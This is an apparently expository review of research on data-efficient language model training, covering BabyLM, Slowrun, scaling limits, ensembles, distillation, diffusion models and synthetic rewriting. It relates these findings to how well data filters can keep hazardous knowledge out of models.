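The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The dogs by the gate are barking" and "The dogs by the gate is barking". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores about 50 percent. A supplement covers questions and dialogue.

GLUE is a set of classification tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Entrants fine-tune their models on labelled examples of each task before testing them. Warstadt and colleagues had tried putting a few examples in the prompt instead, but their baseline models often scored no better than chance. In-context learning evidently needs more than a child-sized corpus, at least with ordinary methods, and Gul and colleagues still call it an open problem for models this small.

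A third test, MSGS, measures which rule a model learns when its training examples fit more than one. Suppose "The big dog barked" is labeled 1 and "A dog barked" is labeled 0. The label could depend on a superficial feature, the word "the", or on a grammatical one, the presence of an adjective. The test then presents "A big dog barked", for which the two rules give different labels. Scores run from −1 for a model that always follows the superficial rule to 1 for one that always follows the grammatical rule.

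Later rounds added EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about objects, space and people. According to *Once Upon a Time* (2025), the 2025 tests also correlate a model's probabilities with human data, including measurements of how people read. Steuer and colleagues, who entered in 2023, found that models with higher benchmark scores were not better at predicting how people process language.

### The first winner

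Thirty-one teams submitted 162 models in 2023. ELC-BERT, by Charpentier and Samuel, won both tracks. The table compares it with the organisers' best baseline and with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
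| Best baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The best BLiMP score in the competition was about 3 percent short of human performance. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that models would probably reach human level on such tests within a few years.

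ELC-BERT's overall lead of 0.03 over Llama 2 is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on one test, MSGS. That test counts for a fifth of the overall score, and ELC-BERT's advantage on it contributes 0.04. The two models are about equal on grammar, and Llama 2 is ahead on GLUE, even though it only saw examples in the prompt while ELC-BERT could be trained on them. Still, it is remarkable that ELC-BERT matches Llama 2 on grammar after training on roughly a twenty-thousandth as much text.

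ELC-BERT is a masked language model, like Google's earlier BERT. Instead of predicting the next token, it fills in tokens that the training procedure has hidden, using the words on both sides. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists, and each layer combines information from different positions in the passage. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer receives, so all earlier layers count equally. ELC-BERT instead learns how much each layer should draw on every earlier one:

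x_n = w_(n,0) y_0 + w_(n,1) y_1 + … + w_(n,n−1) y_(n−1)

Here x_n is the input to layer n, y_0 is the original list of numbers, and each other y is the output of an earlier layer. The model learns the weights w along with its other parameters, so a late layer can take its input mostly from a much earlier layer instead of the one just before it. The final layer's output gives a probability for every possible hidden token, and training adjusts all the parameters to make the correct token more likely.

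This change probably explains only a small part of the success. ELC-BERT builds on LTG-BERT, an existing design that combines several improvements to the standard architecture, and Warstadt and colleagues think this design explains much of the success. ELC-BERT was also trained for a very long time, with over 450 passes over the larger corpus and over 2,000 over the smaller one, compared with 20 for the baselines. In the Strict track, it therefore processed about 45 billion words from a corpus of only 100 million.

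### Later rounds

GPT-BERT won both main tracks of the 2024 BabyLM Challenge. It trains one model on two tasks: predicting the next token from the preceding text, as GPT models do, and filling in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, as BERT does. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that models still fell short of people on BLiMP and scored close to chance on EWoK, which tests things that small children know.

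Other tests confirm that the models do learn grammar. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) examined eight models from the 2024 round and found that they had learned a wide range of grammatical constructions, including some that are hard to tell apart on the surface. Wilcox et al. (2025) also conclude that models can learn robust grammar from a human-sized corpus, though not yet by methods a child could plausibly use.

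*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* by Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) covers the 2025 round, which introduced the limit on repeated passes and ranked language skills separately from likeness to people. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that Edman and Fraser's masked model won the language-skills ranking in Strict-Small. The model adjusts which tokens it hides as training goes on. The organisers nevertheless kept GPT-BERT as a baseline for 2026, which suggests that no later design has clearly replaced it.

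The 2026 round adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese and ends with a workshop in late October. A separate competition for Chinese has already finished. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), models that process text in both directions, as BERT does, won all three tracks, although a GPT-style model came third overall among 18 teams.

### Ideas from childhood that did not help

In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried curriculum learning, which starts a model on easy text, much as parents and schools start children on easy sentences. The teams sorted text by sentence length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, or enlarged the vocabulary gradually, but most found no consistent benefit.

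The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes one exception from 2024. Suchir Salhan and colleagues had the model fill in missing nouns and verbs first, then added other kinds of words, without changing the order of the text. This improved results in several languages.

Adding images did not help either. No entry in the image track beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025. In another track, a larger model gave the small one feedback, as a parent might, but none of these entries outperformed the text-only models. The organisers have since dropped both as separate tracks, partly because few teams entered.

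Pictures did not give the models even a small advantage, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that the senses help children learn from so few words. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that current architectures are bad at combining several kinds of input. Still pictures with captions are also a poor substitute for the real objects a child can see and handle.

### Words from one child's recordings

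A model can learn some words from images if the task is simple enough. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes a New York University experiment in which Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of footage from a head-mounted camera. A child named Sam wore the camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the footage covers perhaps one percent of Sam's waking life in that period.

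The model received still frames paired with transcripts of what people said at the time. One part converted the images into lists of numbers and another did the same for the words, so that matching images and words ended up with similar lists. Nobody labelled the objects, and people often talked about things that were not in view.

In one test, the model had to choose which of four frames showed a named object, such as a ball. It was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These frames came from its training footage, but the model also recognised many objects in new pictures. It learned tens of words. It did very well on "sand" and "car", while its results for "hand" and "room" were at or below chance. Lake notes that this doesn't match the order in which children learn words.

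The experiment shows that a general-purpose learner can connect some nouns with objects without any built-in knowledge of language. It did not test verbs, sentence structure or abstract ideas. Most children understand about 300 words by the age of two, but Sam could also learn from the 99 percent of the day that was not in the model's training data.

### Slowrun

BabyLM's limit on repetition makes sense for comparisons with children, but a developer who is short of text has no reason to observe it. Slowrun, a benchmark that Vegesna and colleagues introduced in 2026, has no such limit. Entrants train on a fixed sample of 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) describes Slowrun as an extreme case of scarce data with essentially unlimited computation.

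Results are often expressed as a data-efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more text a standard method would need to reach the same loss. The standard here is nanochat, a small open-source training program. *q0* (2026) gives the reference losses, taking the best of three nanochat model sizes at each amount of text:

| Training tokens for nanochat | Loss | Multiplier for the same loss from 100 million tokens |
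|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.73 | 1 |
| 200 million | 3.88 | 2 |
| 400 million | 3.37 | 4 |
| 1 billion | 3.05 | 10 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.97 | 14 |

A loss between two measured points gets a multiplier between theirs. A model with a loss of 4.73 predicts about as well as one that always gives the right token a probability of one in 114. At a loss of 3.05, that probability is one in 21.

On 19 March 2026, Q Labs, which runs the benchmark, announced that it had reached a multiplier of 10. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, 2026) attributes the result to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters, for a total of 18 billion. The recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues would have used 360 times as much text to train each model.

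*q0*, which appeared in June, improved on a baseline whose multiplier was already 10. Its discussion of the reference curve between 1 and 1.4 billion tokens suggests that the new multipliers are between 10 and 14. In both cases, the method's developers measured the result themselves.

Multipliers in this range are also imprecise. Nanochat's loss falls by only 0.044 between 1 and 1.2 billion tokens, so an error of 0.01 changes the multiplier by about half a point. The reference curve has irregularities of roughly 0.01. Loss falls by 0.020 between 1.4 and 1.6 billion tokens and then by 0.034 over the next 200 million, although each drop should normally be smaller than the one before. A difference between multipliers of 11 and 12 therefore means little.

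Part of the tenfold gain may come from repetition. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on fresh text. If the nanochat runs made a single pass, four ordinary passes over the Slowrun sample would alone bring the multiplier close to 4. Even the full tenfold gain is small compared with a roughly 100,000-fold gap between people and models.

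### Grammar, facts and filters

Grammar is easy to learn from little text because nearly every sentence demonstrates it. A corpus of 10 million words contains about a million ten-word sentences, and most of them show English word order and subject-verb agreement. The same corpus might mention the cause of botulism once, or never. This difference in frequency probably explains much of the gap between the BLiMP and EWoK scores. It also suggests that a filter could leave in a few scattered facts about a hazardous subject without the model learning much from them.

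A textbook left in the data after filtering is more worrying because it repeats the central ideas of its subject on almost every page, much as ordinary text repeats grammar. The details of a particular procedure may appear only once, so a model might learn to write fluently about the subject well before it could guide anyone through the procedure.

The competition's tests are poorly suited to checking this. In 2023 the organisers removed every test example containing a word that occurred less than twice in the 10-million-word corpus, to avoid testing models on words they had never seen. This filter is fair in a test of language, but it also excluded nearly all technical vocabulary. None of the main tests requires a model to recall a scientific fact, plan an experiment or find the error in a failed procedure.

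Slowrun's web sample includes any technical text that happens to be in it, but the loss is averaged over all tokens, so better predictions of common phrases can hide a lack of progress on rare facts. Its record matches the loss of an ordinary model trained on about a billion tokens. Rathi and Radford trained their smallest unfiltered model on a similar amount, from a corpus rich in medicine, and it was still too weak for medical exams to be informative. This suggests that a tenfold gain in sample efficiency at this scale still leaves a model far from technical competence.

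All these models also learned from scratch, without the background in chemistry and biology that a large model gets from its corpus. Their weak results on world knowledge therefore can't show that it would be harmless to leave 10 million words of virology in that corpus.

The long training runs matter more for open-weight models than for a developer's own filter. A developer who trains on trillions of tokens doesn't have the compute for 2,000 passes over all of them, so text that a filter misses will normally be repeated only a few times. Someone who downloads the finished model can collect 10 million words on one subject and train on them as often as they like. ELC-BERT shows that thousands of passes over a collection that small can still help a model learn, at least when it is learning grammar.

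## How far better training methods stretch a fixed corpus

The Slowrun record suggests that developers can partly make up for scarce text with more computation. They can train a larger model, train several models, make more passes over the corpus, or have a model generate new text from the old. In most measurements, these methods reduce the text needed by a factor of about one to five, while the gap in sample efficiency between models and people is roughly 100,000-fold.

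### The limit on size alone

Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, but under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues there is a limit to how much less. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must train a larger model on less text. A model is compute-optimal if no other split of the same budget between size and text would give a lower loss.

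Suppose the developer makes a compute-optimal model 1 percent larger and trains it on 1 percent less text. The penalty for limited size, A/N^a, shrinks by a fraction 0.01a, and the penalty for limited text, B/D^b, grows by a fraction 0.01b. At the optimum these changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is therefore b/a times the text penalty, and together they come to

(1 + b/a) × B/D^b

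An infinitely large model has no size penalty. If it reaches the same loss with D′ tokens, its text penalty alone must equal that sum:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Cancelling B and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of text gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the saving is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same equation to new training runs and got a = 0.283 and b = 0.435. The saving is then 2.54 to the power 2.30, also about 8.5. The agreement is partly luck, since the uncertainty in the newer exponents allows a saving anywhere from about 6 to 13.

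Patel's "factor of ~10" in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is a fair rounding of this result. Patel also claims that other constants would not change the nature of the result, and the formula supports this. Because ln(1 + x) is less than x, the saving cannot exceed e^(1/a) for any b. That limit is 19 for the original exponent and 34 for the newer one. A 100,000-fold saving would require a below 0.09.

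Most of the reduction in text comes from the first increases in model size. With the original exponents, a model ten times larger than the compute-optimal one needs 3.7 times less text, and a model a hundred times larger needs 6 times less. By Patel's figures, the brain has about twenty times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters. If each synapse counted as one parameter, this difference in size would reduce the text needed by a factor of only 4.5.

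The calculation covers one family of training methods. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models trained on each token once. A better method could lower B or raise b, and the formula doesn't limit how far. Its additive form also fails when text is scarce. Under the equation, the advantage of training on 400 million tokens rather than 100 million is the same for small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that this advantage grows with model size when models train repeatedly on a limited corpus. A large model therefore benefits less from its size when it has little training text, and 8.5 is probably too optimistic for very small corpora.

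### Unlimited computation and 200 million tokens

Computation for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3 percent. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, how low the loss can go with a fixed 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation.

They began with the usual remedies, repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both eventually raised the loss because the model overfitted, meaning that it memorised details of its training text that didn't help with new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team had tuned the number of passes for each. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75.

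Much stronger weight decay fixed this problem. Because this setting keeps shrinking the parameters, one stays large only if the text keeps pushing it back up. Patterns that recur throughout the corpus do this constantly, while the peculiarities of a single web page do so only when that page comes round. Most developers set weight decay to about 0.1. The best value for the largest models in the experiment was 3.2, and with it larger models were better again. Their losses fitted the curve

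L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. As N grows, the first term vanishes and the loss approaches 3.43, the curve's asymptote.

Ensembles did better still. The team trained several models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text, then averaged the scores they gave to each possible next token. An ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the curve predicts for a single infinitely large one. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that several clues in a passage may point to the right answer, and that a single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models rely on different ones. Consistent with this theory, the best members for a large ensemble were somewhat overfitted, trained with twice as many passes over the text and half as much weight decay as the best single model.

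Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process the prompt. The team therefore used an ensemble of eight models to generate new text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this and the original text, a technique called distillation. The generated text reflects the ensemble's combined predictions of what is likely to come next, which the small model could not have learned from the original text alone. The small model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

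Distillation also worked with a single teacher the same size as the student. This seems paradoxical, because the teacher was trained only on the same 200 million tokens. The same theory explains the result as a hidden ensemble of two models. The student learns from the teacher's text, but it also picks up some different clues because it starts from its own random values.

### How to read the multiplier of 5.17

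The experiment's main result is that the best recipe needs 5.17 times less text than the standard one. This figure is based on an extrapolated loss that no trained model reached. Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of up to five members at each of four model sizes and, for each size, estimated the loss of an ensemble with infinitely many members. They then fitted a curve through the four estimates and extrapolated it to infinitely large members, which gave a loss of 3.17.

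To turn this loss into an amount of text, they trained standard models on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. On a curve fitted to those results, the standard recipe reaches a loss of 3.17 with 5.17 times as much text, or just over a billion tokens. Reading the token count off the curve is fairly safe because a billion lies inside the tested range, but the 3.17 estimate is less certain. The asymptote for single models varied by up to 0.02 between repetitions of the experiment, and an error of that size in the 3.17 estimate would change the multiplier by about 7 percent. The actual error may be larger, since one set of curves was fitted to the results of another.

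The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiplier of 3.75. A single model of that size with strong weight decay had a multiplier of 2.09, compared with 2.29 at the limit. The baseline for all these figures already repeats its text as often as is useful, so the savings would be larger compared with a single pass.

Kim and colleagues report a much larger reduction in data, 17.5-fold, from an experiment on mathematics. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a finished model, on 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while the existing recipe reached 39.2 percent with the whole collection.

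This comparison favors the new method because the team tuned its own settings, while the model trained on all 73 billion tokens used settings from an earlier paper. Just updating the model after smaller batches of text raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent when training on 4 billion tokens, and this might well have helped on the full collection too. A single well-tuned model reached 35.8 percent, so the claim to match the result from the full collection depends on the ensemble. Even so, the ensemble's result suggests that developers often use far more specialist text than a trained model needs.

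### Where extra computation stops paying

Xu and colleagues looked for savings beyond strong weight decay. Their method, masked-input regularisation, trains the model on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden. The model still has to predict the next token both times. With some of the words missing, it can't rely on recognising the exact passage, so it has to use more general clues. The total loss to minimise is

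L(original passage) + λ × L(passage with hidden tokens)

where λ sets how much the second part counts. On 100 million tokens, this lowered the loss at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain was only 0.006 for the smallest model but about 0.03 for the largest, which is what one would expect if larger models are more prone to memorise. From runs on 200 to 400 million tokens, the team estimates that the method is worth 1.3 times as much text. It is a modest but credible gain, because the baseline already had well-tuned weight decay.

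Computation can replace text only up to a point, and Qin and colleagues tried to measure where it stops. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on a fresh corpus of D tokens plus D′ derived tokens, which were either repetitions of the same text or paraphrases of it. They then changed the scaling law so that a derived token counts as only a fraction η of a fresh one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

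The value of η is close to 1 for the first few derived tokens and falls as their number grows. As a developer adds more, their total worth approaches a ceiling of R* × D fresh tokens. This ceiling is lower for larger models and for models trained on more fresh text per parameter.

The fitted constants show roughly how fast it falls. The table shows the most that endless repetition or paraphrasing could achieve, as a multiple of the original corpus, for a model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

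| Model size | Limit with repetition | Limit with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 7 billion | 2.5 | 1.03 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 | 1.00 |

Only the top row is within the range of the experiments. The bottom row extrapolates to models more than a thousand times larger, and the constants have wide error bars, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. Qin and colleagues conclude that the common advice to train for four passes over the data suits models of about 3 billion parameters with the usual amount of text, and that larger models should be trained for fewer. They expect paraphrasing to stop helping at 7 billion parameters, or with four times the usual amount of text.

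This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose fitted curves predict that the fivefold saving will persist for larger corpora. Much of the difference comes from how much text each model has for its size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters and 200 million tokens has one token for every seven parameters, a ratio over a hundred times lower than in the table above. Qin and colleagues' law also predicts large gains from derived text at that ratio. So a developer with far more computing power than text can save a lot, while one who trains a very large model on 20 tokens per parameter has little to gain from going over them again.

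### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens in a passage rather than predict the next token. The share of tokens hidden is random, from almost none to all. To write text, the model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps. During training, each pass over a passage hides a different set of tokens, so the same text provides new prediction tasks.

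Early comparisons trained diffusion and autoregressive models on a single pass over the data. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained both on repeated passes over a limited corpus, and with enough computation the diffusion models overtook the autoregressive ones. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover, which came sooner for larger models and later for larger or better corpora. Their billion-parameter diffusion model, trained on many repetitions of only a billion tokens, scored over 56 percent on HellaSwag and over 33 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 percent on either.

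Ni and colleagues attribute the advantage to three things: the model learns to predict tokens in any order, it does more computation on each passage, and the random gaps keep producing new training examples. Adding noise to the inputs and parameters of ordinary models improved them but did not eliminate the advantage.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit of diffusion models to the random removal of tokens rather than to their design. It reports that ordinary models can match or beat diffusion models if trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after training 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. Strong weight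 decay reduced the losses to 3.48 and 3.42, respectively.

The original gap had disappeared in that last comparison. The ordinary model's small lead doesn't prove that it is better, because a diffusion model's loss is an upper estimate. Masked-input regularisation still adds a gain of 1.3 times on top of weight decay, so some of the efficiency of diffusion models is real, and developers can get it without changing how their models generate text.

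### Text that a model generates from the corpus

A model can learn more by training on text that another model derived from the same corpus. Rewriting adds no information, but a model does not extract all the information in its corpus. Similarly, students learn from worked examples even though a good enough reader could work out every solution from the rest of the textbook.

Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, use connections between documents that ordinary pretraining misses. They search the corpus for pairs of related documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a research paper on the transformer (the standard design for language models) and a program that implements it. Yang and colleagues then train a model to write one document of each pair given the other. They run this model over the whole corpus and add its output to the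 training data.

To write the second document, the model has to work out the idea behind the first and express it differently, so the results vary more than paraphrases do. In runs of up to a trillion tokens, models with 3 and 6 billion parameters trained this way did better than models trained for equally long on repeated text. They achieved up to 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data, that corresponds to about six times as much text, but this estimate is rough and uses the best result. The method also relies on a separate model to find the related pairs.

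Plain rewriting is more common, but it is harder to tell how much of its benefit comes from the corpus. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document in a 200-million-token corpus as an encyclopedia article 32 times. Adding these versions to the training data of a 300-million-parameter model had the same effect as making the corpus 1.48 times as large. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the multiplier to 1.64. The best method, which split each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how one piece leads to the next, raised it to 1.80.

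Ensembles of models trained on any of these mixtures also beat ensembles trained only on the original text, so the gains from rewriting add to those from ensembling. Distilling a model into a copy of itself gives gains that do not add to those from ensembling, which fits the theory that such self-distillation is already implicitly a form of ensembling.

The Llama model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it may have added facts of its own to the rewrites. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that a student model five times larger gained even more from the same rewrites, although it had less to learn from the Llama model. They also cite earlier work in which the Llama model learned a set of facts better by training on its own rephrasings.

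Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) published a stricter test in October, in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a rewriting model on 5 billion tokens of educational web text. The only outside data they used was a set of 1,000 rewritten documents, which taught the model to follow the instructions. This model, which was the same size as the one later trained on its rewrites, turned the corpus into tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations and lists of questions and answers.

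At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of original and rewritten text gave a lower loss than the best run on the original text alone. Models that trained longer benefited from more rewritten text. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13 percent to 71 percent as compute grew eightfold. These figures include the compute used to write the new text. This is good evidence that restating a corpus lets a model learn more from it. However, the runs on original text began to overfit after three passes, while the models of Kim and colleagues kept improving for eight or more, so stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap.

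Roberts and colleagues also dispute the prediction that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters. They trained a model with 22 billion parameters on a mixture with 32 percent rewritten text. Its loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model that used the same total computation on original text alone. But original text was plentiful, and the rewrites came from an outside model trained on 11 trillion tokens, including a lot of code. A third of the average improvement came from a single collection of code, and loss on C4, an ordinary sample of the web, did not improve. The experiment shows that large models can benefit from rewrites by a model trained on other data. It did not test whether they benefit from rewrites of text they have already been trained on.

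### Practice on abstract patterns

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a language model on sequences of grids produced by cellular automata before it saw any text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding one of a few symbols, and at every step a fixed rule changes each cell according to its neighbours. In the neural version, the rule is a small neural network with random parameters, so every grid follows a different rule. The team converted thousands of these sequences into tokens, discarded those that were too simple, and trained the model to predict what came next.

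To predict the grid, the model has to infer a hidden rule from the steps so far and apply it to the next one. This is meant to teach a general skill of finding patterns in context that makes language easier to learn. After a warm-up on 164 million tokens of automata, models of up to 3 billion parameters predicted text up to 6 percent better and learned up to 1.6 times faster. This warm-up even worked better than one on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

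Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026 and traced the gain mostly to how training starts. With the original random starting values, they found an improvement of 5.4 percent. When they used smaller starting values for the part of the model that represents tokens, the models with and without automata both improved, but the one without improved more, enough to erase the difference. They also found a possible reason why ordinary text had done so badly as a warm-up. Previous studies reset the optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, between the warm-up and the main training. After a warm-up on ordinary text, this reset is unnecessary and worsens the final result.

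They then tested whether the practice is worth the computing it uses. In one test, every model had the same amount of computing and the same 100 million tokens of text. Some used part of their computing to train on automata or other artificial data, such as long strings of nested brackets, while others used all of it to train repeatedly on the text. The models trained only on text predicted text better in every case. They also did better when text was plentiful, and in a longer run on 50 billion tokens.

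Practice on automata did help when it was added to normal training instead of replacing part of it, but only for models that read 50 or 100 million tokens of text. By a billion tokens the benefit was gone. Stern and colleagues found that models forget the artificial patterns once they start training on language. Mixing the patterns into the text throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve how well the models predicted text. Practice on automata may give a model a head start on a child-sized corpus, but it is unlikely to save much text for a model that reads trillions of tokens.

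### The savings compared

The multipliers use different baselines, so a larger number doesn't always mean a better method.

| Method | Text saved | Size of corpus | Compared with | Shown to combine with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large model | 8.5 times (theory) | Any | Compute-optimal model, one pass | Not tested |
| Strong weight decay and larger models | 2.1 times (2.3 at the limit) | 200 million tokens | Tuned repetition | Ensembles |
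| The same, with ensembles | 3.75 times (5.2 at the limit) | 200 million | Tuned repetition | Rewritten text |
| Ensembles in continued mathematics training | 17.5 times | 4 billion | Older recipe on 73 billion tokens | Repetition, smaller batches |
| Masked-input regularisation | 1.3 times | 200 to 400 million | Strong weight decay | Strong weight decay |
| Diffusion models | Little, if both models have strong weight decay | 100 million | Ordinary model | Strong weight decay |
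| Rewriting by an outside model | 1.5 to 1.8 times | 200 million | Strong weight decay | Ensembles |
| Text from related documents | Up to 60% of the gain from 20 times the text | Runs of up to 1 trillion | Repetition, equal training | Not tested |
| Cellular automata | Up to 1.6 times at first, none at equal computation | 100 million and more | Same model without automata | Not tested |

Nobody has combined all the methods that work. If the limit of 5.2, the 1.3 from masked inputs and the 1.8 from inserted explanations simply multiplied, the total would be about 12, slightly more than Slowrun's tenfold saving. That is generous, because overlapping methods usually achieve less together and the 1.8 depends on a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The product excludes the 8.5-fold saving from infinite size because the 5.2 already assumes models of unlimited size. The baselines include repetition,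 so a developer who makes only one pass over the data could gain up to another factor of four by repeating it. That would bring the total to about 50 and reduce a 100,000-fold gap to 2,000-fold.

Leading developers would not have enough computing power to do most of this for their whole corpus anyway. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models, each over a hundred times larger than the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens and trained for about 16 passes. Training it took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as one compute-optimal pass over the same text. Scaling up the largest current pretraining runs by the same factor would take fifty times the computation projected for 2030 in the forecast mentioned earlier.

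Rewriting is the exception, since developers already use it in many large corpora. They can also filter the rewrites, which gives them a second chance to catch a hazardous document, perhaps in a plainer form. But if the filter misses the rewrites too, the experiments above suggest that the model will learn more from them than from training on the original again.

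## How fast data efficiency is improving and what forecasters expect

The savings in the previous section come from single experiments, most of them on small corpora. To predict when a leading model could master a subject from one textbook, forecasters would want to know how much less text such models need each year, but no published source measures this. People often cite rates of "algorithmic progress" instead. Recent estimates are mostly around 3 to 6 times a year, but they measure the reduction in computation needed to reach the same performance, which can happen without any saving in text.

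### Compute saved and data saved

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed to predict text at a given level halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold saving each year. To get this figure, they extended the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues. They assumed that better methods act as if they enlarged both the model and the corpus, so that after t years N parameters and D tokens are worth

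N_eff = N × r_N^t  and  D_eff = D × r_D^t

Here r_N is the yearly gain in parameter efficiency and r_D the yearly gain in data efficiency. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so the yearly saving in computation is

r_C = r_N × r_D

A threefold saving in computation could therefore mean a threefold saving in text, a 1.7-fold saving in both text and model size, or no saving in text.

Some advances save computation by using more text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this cuts the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models, but the smaller model needs more training text. Masked-input regularisation instead uses extra computation to save text, and Xu and colleagues present it only as a gain in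 data efficiency.

Ho and colleagues' fitted equation separates gains in data efficiency from gains in parameter efficiency. It attributes 17 percent of the improvement between a simple 2012 network and GPT-3 to data efficiency, 2 percent to parameter efficiency, and the rest to larger models and corpora. But Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, calls this split weak evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The error ranges are very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the result.

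The equation also can't separate the effects of a better learner from those of better text, since both reduce the number of tokens a model needs. The difference matters for filtering because if a model improved only through its developer removing more spam, it would learn no more than its predecessor from a textbook that the filter missed.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have looked at data more directly. In computer vision, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that new methods helped more when computation was scarce than when data was scarce. Results from reinforcement learning are more encouraging. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dorner of programs that learn video games and simulated physical tasks, in which the best sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, or grew by a factor of 1.6 to 5.3 a year. Sample efficiency can evidently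 improve quickly when researchers compete on it, though here they could tune their programs to fixed sets of tasks.

### How uncertain the rates are

The published rates are rough even as measures of computation. Epoch AI's review lists four studies with central estimates of 3x, 3x, 6x and 16x per year, and their error ranges together run from about 1.1x to 300x. Ho's guess, which also covers post-training, is 10x per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x.

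Companies' own figures are no better supported. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of "maybe ~4x/year" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's safety policy gives 3 times a year for training after pretraining, which it calls an informal estimate. Both figures concern computation, and neither comes with a published measurement.

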